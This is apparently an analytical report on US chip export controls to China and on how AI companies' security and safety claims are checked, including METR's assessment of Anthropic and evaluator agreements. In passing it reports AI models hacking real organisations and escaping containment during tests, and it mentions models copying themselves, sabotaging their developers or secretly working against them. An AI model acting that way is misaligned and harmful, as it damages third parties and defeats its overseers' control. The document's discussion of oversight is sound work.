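It can be hard to tell whether chips are being smuggled into China or rented to Chinese companies abroad. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in South East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling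 any. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025, fewer than the number Nvidia initially couldn't find at Megaspeed.

Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price Megaspeed paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips. The mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

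Electricity use can also reveal smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A firm in Bangkok had reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on December 3 he testified at a Senate hearing that he now believed it was happening, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

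Smuggling and renting are both hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that unless sellers of computing power are required to check who their customers are, the US government can't know how much of it China uses. If Grunewald's estimate is right, Chinese developers would lose almost half their computing power if smuggling and remote use stopped completely. They would make up the loss in about eight months if better algorithms kept saving computing power at the same rate as before. The US rule of November 2026 requires licences for the larger rentals, but it is too recent to have affected any published measure of Chinese models.

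### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates compare the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Each time an open model scores higher than all earlier open models, the tracker measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. A third comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

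| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Artificial Analysis's index, best open model in mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or concentrate on the skills they test. The model then does better on the test than on real work. The larger lag on private questions is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would notice.

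An open model can also fall further behind the best closed models in ability, measured in points, while appearing to catch up in months. If the closed models gain two points a month, an open model that is 8 points behind is four months behind. If their progress doubles to four points a month and the gap widens to 10 points, the open model is only two and a half months behind.

The measured gap also depends on the date. The online tracker's widest gap, 9.8 months, comes from the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the smallest gap in the benchmark comparison comes around the release of DeepSeek R1 the following month. A single release can close much of the gap in a day, and the lag then grows until the next one. A measure taken only on the days when open models set records will therefore show a smaller lag than an average over the whole year.

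An average score can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 by almost 24 points on the ExploitBench hacking test. These comparisons leave out closed Chinese models, such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and models that American companies use only internally.

Whichever measure is best, the lag is much shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. If the size of the largest data centre decided everything, the eight-month halving rate would put China about

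8 × log₂ 14 ≈ 30 months

behind. The companies don't devote a whole data centre to one model, and Chinese developers also have chips elsewhere. They can save on experiments too, because American releases show them which approaches work.

There is still good reason to think the shortage slows them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Their statements fit the satellite evidence, though executives may also find the shortage a convenient excuse for trailing their competitors. Brookings, another think tank, adds that Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some Chinese companies would therefore have bought fewer chips than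 their American rivals even without export controls.

### What distillation explains

Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from American computing power without having the chips, because the American company runs the expensive model that produces the training material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation has since become common in industry. It can pass on particular skills, but not a leading model's full abilities.

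On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies specified which American models each company had targeted and described the fake accounts and resellers it used to hide its identity. They accused Z.ai, for example, of collecting billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained through malicious distillation.

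The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when they met US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu. They called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. They are right that distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The American complaint is stronger where a company used false identities to get around a developer's terms, which usually restrict using a model's answers to build a competitor.

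Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. The three agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American officials and people close to the Chinese companies each have reason to emphasize their own side's contribution, whether American models or Chinese engineering.

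The future gap between American and Chinese models may help settle the question. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If detection improves and Chinese models then fall further behind, his argument will look much stronger.

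The three agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Legitimate researchers would get a warning, but an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights defeats export controls more completely than smuggling does, because anyone can get a copy without breaking the law. Khawam notes that the developer then loses control of the model. Even if US law covered published weights, the US government could not recall a Chinese model from people who had already downloaded it.

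Open weights also let Chinese companies get around their shortage of chips, since other people can run the models for them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A Brazilian bank that runs a Kimi model on its own Nvidia chips is not renting anything to a Chinese company, so the November rule doesn't apply to it. Moonshot gains users and influence, but it can't use the bank's chips to train its next model. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of Chinese models without much limiting how many people use them.

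### Who is safer if China is slower?

The answer depends on which rival is the concern. The Chinese armed forces don't need the world's best model to benefit from AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes researchers training domestic military systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Keeping every advanced chip out of China might not prevent this, but having fewer chips would limit how many such systems the armed forces could run at once.

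Criminals are a different problem because they can use whatever anyone publishes. If an open model takes four months to match today's best closed model at hacking, defenders have that long to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Anthropic's trusted-access programme for Mythos is meant to help them. The time is wasted if hospitals and small companies don't install the fixes. Chip controls give defenders more time only to the extent that they slow Chinese training.

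Export controls do least to prevent accidents in the leading country. The models that broke into real organisations during tests in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A larger American lead would reduce this danger only if American companies used it to work more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that a longer slowdown would need matching restraint from China. An agreement would probably be easier to reach and check if only a few organisations had the largest systems. But a company might also speed up to defend its lead.

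### The argument over tighter controls

Anthropic wants tighter export controls. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies should keep their advantage in computing power because authoritarian governments could use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would gain from weaker rivals.

Several think tanks that do not sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted sales of the H200 chip would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029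 at the earliest.

Huang, whose company Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, counters that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and eliminate the leverage that comes from its dependence on American ones. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), Chinese chipmakers had 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. These figures support Huang's point about substitution, but because the market is short of chips, a large share of it can still be a small number of chips.

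Huawei benefits from the loss of its main competitor, and one of its executives went further than Huang, claiming that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). That claim is hard to reconcile with Shilov's (2026) later report, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei could not spare chips for customers abroad. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a more moderate position, that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

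Controls also cause problems outside China. Allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule of 2025, and the November 2026 rule brought new licence requirements for five countries. Governments that have to ask Washington for chips have more reason to look for another supplier. The harm to science is less well documented. Chip rules don't stop Chinese and American researchers from writing papers together, but a Chinese university that wants to repeat a safety experiment on a large model faces the same chip shortage as a Chinese company. Mutual suspicion may also discourage researchers from sharing what they find.

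Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two possible policies. In one, the US lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, the US stops smuggling and uncontrolled renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of computing power installed in the US to the total available to Chinese firms, including chips they use abroad.

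| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows fast | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement and fast growth in Chinese production would leave the same fivefold gap by 2030 as the looser policy and slow growth. Limits on the machines and memory needed to make chips may therefore matter as much in the long run as limits on the chips themselves. Rhodium Group expects neither policy to be fully adopted, because American officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

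### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how fast China would have progressed without the controls. On the online tracker, the gap between open and closed models shrank from almost ten months to under four while the controls were in force. Critics can take this as a sign that the controls failed, but supporters can reply that with unlimited chips, Chinese companies would have caught up completely or taken the lead.

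The US changed its export controls at least five times between 2023 and November 2026, sometimes to loosen them and sometimes to tighten them. A model may have been trained on chips the developer bought under earlier rules, so it is hard to attribute changes in models to a particular change in the rules.

Beijing's choices and American spending also make it harder to judge the effect of export controls. Rhodium Group describes China as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, which might partly explain why so few H200s have arrived since sales became legal. If SpaceX doubled the size of Colossus 2, Horinger would be smaller by comparison even if US controls had no effect on Huawei.

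The November rule may be a better test than earlier rules, because data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese developers will soon need licences. Analysts could compare developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that mainly used chips in China. If the first group's models fell behind the second's over the following year, the rule would be a likely cause. But analysts would need to know how much each developer rented, and most developers have little reason to tell them.

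## Who checks that AI companies follow security norms?

The best evidence that an AI company is secure would also help someone break into it. A legislator could learn a lot about whether model weights are safe from a red team's latest list of weaknesses, but a thief could use the same list to steal them. Similarly, internal data on how quickly a company's models are improving could be evidence of danger, but it could also show competitors how to catch up. Companies can't publish all of this, so checking falls to people who are given access by the company or by law.

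Much of what needs checking also happens before the public knows a model exists. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, an early model in its Mythos series, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking them. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it promise to guard against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work. Those who don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

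California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it secures unreleased model weights. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company could comply by promising only RAND's SL2, a security level not meant to stop criminal syndicates, and keeping that promise. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

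| Law | Who gets the details | What the company can keep from the public | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office, which receives full reports unless national security law forbids it | Sensitive business information and details that would weaken safeguards | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | The state receives summaries of risks from internal use; the company keeps unredacted documents for five years | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
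| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

A company that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, so readers at least know that something is missing.

SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. The theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to report it.

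New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits start in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its actual defences, which nobody can do just by reading a redacted framework.

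### Four models from RAND

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in seven US systems for enforcing security rules, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They concluded that such a system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, more companies failed to adopt the security measures. Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways to govern AI security.

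| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects high-risk developers, tests their defences and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government pass a check by an outside assessor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
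| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, and certified companies appear in a public registry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own practices, with intelligence and technical help from the government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' expectations, since nobody has tried the first three models on frontier AI companies. The reasoning is plausible, because if a company can leave a scheme whenever it likes, the organisers have to keep the requirements mild enough for it to stay. Still, an industry consortium has the advantage that its members run the systems and know which measures would work in practice.

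Authorisation for federal use motivates a company to follow security norms only as far as the company wants to sell to the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 suggests that a developer may risk that business over a condition it dislikes. It also suggests that an administration could use authorisation to punish a company for something unrelated to security.

The laws in California and New York don't match any of the four. They carry legal penalties, but each company largely writes its own requirements, so a regulator can punish a company for breaking its commitments but not for committing to too little. This makes the laws weak on one of the things RAND considers essential.

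Audits also need an agreed method, because without one, two companies could both pass after very different checks. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among priorities in AI security.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn and then tell the public. METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from using AI in the research. Although METR did not audit the company's defences, an auditor who did would face the same conflict between publishing evidence and keeping it confidential.

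METR's access was unusually good. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

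Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

These two uncertainties compound each other. If the rate has doubled, AI is adding 0.8 times the old rate of progress. At METR's lower and higher figures, the same 80% share gives

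0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

AI's contribution could therefore vary almost sevenfold even if the 80% figure is correct. Readers need the underlying evidence to narrow that range, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### What readers can check

The published assessment includes the benchmark analysis, so readers can examine it. The analysis uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or it may tune its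 models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Readers can't see some of the evidence that could help settle such questions. METR published a table of what it could not discuss, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. The table still helps readers tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Without it, they could mistake a heavily redacted assessment for one with little evidence behind it.

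The access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report that outsiders could not have found. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore correct for that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

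In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

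METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Dropping the check matters at least as much as a redaction, because outsiders can't judge a company's priorities without knowing how it uses its resources.

### Was the redaction justified?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument even for someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits. A rival that learns which methods worked can skip the experiments that didn't, which would speed up an industry that Anthropic's chief executive has been calling on to slow down.

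But the redactions also served Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the hidden details were among its most valuable secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit, and readers of delayed research papers have the same problem.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full assessment on November 27. Anthropic refused a week later. Writing for the company, White (2026) said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was too sensitive to share, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic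 could still show it to a committee in private.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic redacted the assessment because competitors could use the information, but a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, since MPs and their staff are not set up to protect secrets that a foreign intelligence service might want. AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read the full assessment and advise the committee. Anthropic would not have to trust a new organisation, and MPs would get a second opinion from people who understand the evidence.

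Anthropic had not always redacted so much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported none, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. That review relied only on the company's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on much more, so there was more to redact. Better access for evaluators may therefore lead to more heavily redacted publications, so a count of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

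METR also admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Any invited evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, and a company can replace a difficult one without explaining why. Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

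### When the government keeps the secrets

Public officials could provide a check that doesn't depend on a company's invitation, but the US administration has withheld the key documents about its framework for testing frontier models. METR at least told readers what kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. The administration could similarly list the kinds of tests it runs and how each affects a decision, while keeping the test questions classified. Until it does, the public can't tell whether a released model passed a demanding test, an easy one, or none.

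The EU has published its rules, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to incidents in 2026 in which AI models hacked other organisations during tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed such incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

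The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test which reached real companies' computers took place in the real world. The developers could answer that the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate attempt to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and that they meant to keep their models inside one. If that argument succeeds, a developer that accidentally lets a model escape would have more protection than one that openly plans a test on the internet.

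The dates of the tests may also matter, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market. The Commission would have to establish which model was used in each test and whether the company was already offering it in the EU. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act isn't explicit about whether it covers a company's internal use of a model. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after the period when several of the 2026 incidents may have happened.

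### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only the finished model may find problems too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. Apollo works as an embedded evaluator and would benefit if embedded evaluation became the norm, but the incident supports its argument.

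Companies have started giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to give outsiders deep access to information it can't publish, then have them share reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16.

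The terms of these agreements determine what the public learns. Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

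A further, more restrictive condition prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account of ignored warnings may be hard to establish independently.

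In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The evaluators get the materials OpenAI thinks each study needs, so they are less likely to come across a problem nobody asked them to investigate. Goodfire's work is also closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

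Security clearances for evaluators could reduce the fear of leaks, a reasonable fear after the attacks on METR earlier in 2026. But a clearance would not have let METR publish the redacted evidence. Clearances would help more if they let a second team examine the same material. If that team made its own estimate before seeing METR's, and the two agreed, readers would have a better reason to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

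### Checks that don't need publication

Under confidential filing, a regulator receives the full document and the public receives a shorter version. Delaney and colleagues propose dividing risk reports this way, putting defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex and the risk of misbehaving models in a public summary. A regulator that had received both versions of Anthropic's August report could have noticed the difference in emphasis without waiting for METR. The regulator would need staff who understood the figures. It would also need secure storage, because a file describing every leading developer's defences would be a prime target for spies.

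Auditors can also publish findings that would be of little use to a thief, such as whether a red team reached the stand-in for the weights that year and which of RAND's security levels the defences met. But annual audits may be too infrequent. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, models can improve as much between two audits as they used to in two years. Illinois-style audits would work better if a major new model or a serious incident also triggered one.

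Employees know things that auditors may not think to ask about. When employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, SB 53 protects them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. However, the law may not protect an engineer on another team who notices that the model weights are poorly secured.

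Congress is considering stronger measures. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the news site Transformer reported in December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.

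Evaluators with a legal right of entry could continue an awkward inquiry even if the company stopped cooperating, which METR could not do when Anthropic withdrew its cooperation with the check on its computing power. But the evaluators would answer to an administration that has kept its own testing framework secret, and a political appointee might suppress or exaggerate a finding. A good law would require the evaluators to publish a summary of their reasons, send the full evidence to a congressional committee, and let an independent organisation such as METR examine the same records and publicly disagree.
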